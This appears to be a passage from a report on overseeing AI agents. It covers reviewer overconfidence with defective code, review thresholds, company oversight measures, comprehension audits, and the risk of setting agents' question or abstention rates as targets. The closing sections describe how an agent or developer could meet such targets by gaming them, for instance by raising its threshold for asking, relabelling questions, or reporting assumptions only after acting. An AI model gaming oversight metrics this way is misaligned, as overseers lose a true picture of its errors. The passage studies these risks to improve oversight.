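User complaints are an unreliable measure of an agent's errors, particularly after it has asked a question. Even when the agent asked no questions, people reported only 38% of the errors. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error. An agent that starts asking more questions might receive fewer complaints without making fewer mistakes, which is another reason to audit some of the runs in which an agent asks questions.

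### Confidence in defective code

People who review an agent's work can also be overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The participants all had at least basic Python skills, but the researchers didn't specifically recruit professional developers. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

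The participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required checks, for instance by rerunning an example or asking the agent to look again. But these efforts often couldn't reveal the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would.

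A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a warning about a particular run should work better than a general reminder that the agent makes mistakes.

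These results affect the threshold for review. In the example of the one-hour review and the four-hour failure, suppose that reviewers catch only a share $r$ of failures. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, a review pays when

$$4r(1-p)>1.$$

If reviewers catch 39% of failures, as the participants did, the threshold falls from 75% to about 36%. More thorough reviews might be worth the extra time.

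Careless audits also make changes in the error rate harder to detect. If auditors found only 39% of failures, a rise in the true error rate from 29.4% to 35.1% would look like a rise from 11.5% to 13.7%. Detecting it would take about 3,500 audits per period instead of 1,050. Auditors therefore need to run tests that target the requirements of each task rather than rely on their own confidence.

### Who should collect the figures

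The companies that run agents are best placed to collect these figures because they have the logs and the finished work, but they may have reasons not to publish them. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects oversight. They assign the check for defects to companies, and warn that it takes more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend and that the results could expose weak oversight. For governments, they suggest confidential reports on other matters, such as the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI systems to subvert research.

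The 14 measures include neither request rates nor stated confidence. But a company that already checks random outputs for defects would only have to record whether the agent asked a question and how confident it said it was. The company could then calculate the error rate among runs without a question and the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence. Chan and colleagues also want companies to keep lists of the actions AI systems may take without approval. These lists would help explain a sudden drop in approval requests.

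Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for AI-generated research understand it. The auditors would choose a piece of work at short notice and ask those people to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could show that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried this in practice.

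Such an audit tests whether the person who takes over understands the work well enough to do better than the agent, which deferral depends on. It doesn't measure the agent's calibration. When people begin to correct an agent less often, the audit could also show whether they still follow what the agent does.

There is some evidence that people are examining code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues found that by mid-2026, reviewers in open-source AI projects wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024 on code changes with detectable AI use, and 54% fewer on other changes. Fewer comments could also mean better or more repetitive code, so the figures don't prove that reviewers understand less.

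The auditors would need access to the company's internal records. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. With that access, evaluators could also check the agent's error rate. But an auditor who depends on the company for income or continued access may hesitate to report bad results.

### The request rate as a target

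In CHAP, an agent's abstention rate, the share of tasks on which it abstains, is a signal for its operators. Shahid and colleagues say that too many abstentions may point to missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits on the agent's autonomy. Under their sample rules, an agent can be given more autonomy only if its abstention rate is within an expected range, its rates of rejected and corrected work are low, it has had no critical incidents, and a human approves.

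A range for the abstention rate is safer than an upper limit alone because it can reveal when an agent has stopped abstaining. But the rate can stay in range while the agent's judgment deteriorates, because random abstentions count as much as useful ones.

The danger grows when someone has to meet a target. In the example of the three updates, the agent originally asked on 32 of every 100 runs, and 20 of those questions were needed. Suppose a manager demands a request rate of 20%. If the agent's habits of asking stayed the same, it would reach that rate only by never failing. If it cut only needless questions, it would have to cut all 12.

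Raising the threshold for asking is much easier, and one line in the prompt might be enough. In the signal-detection model, if the agent's discrimination stays the same, it would then ask on 34% of the runs that would fail (down from 50%) and 11% of the others (down from 20%). The agent would ask on 20% of all runs, as the manager wanted, but unflagged errors would rise from 20% to 26% of all runs. If answering a question takes six minutes, and doing so on a run that would otherwise fail prevents the failure and saves four hours, users would spend 1.2 fewer hours answering questions per 100 runs but lose about 25 hours to the additional failures.

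A developer could also meet the target by presenting questions as approval requests, which would not reduce interruptions. Or the agent could state its assumptions in the final report, after it has acted on them. If the target is instead to ask more questions, an agent can meet it by asking about everything.

Jarmak uses a curve to illustrate the general problem that a substitute measure can keep improving after the quality it stands for has peaked. She advises watching the relationship between the two. For an agent's questions, this means checking whether the agent still asks them more often on runs that would otherwise fail.

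The error rate among runs without a question isn't a safe target on its own either, because an agent could lower it by asking about all but the easiest tasks. A better target is the total number of unflagged errors and questions, each weighted by the harm or delay it causes, as long as the people who have to meet the target don't choose which runs to audit.
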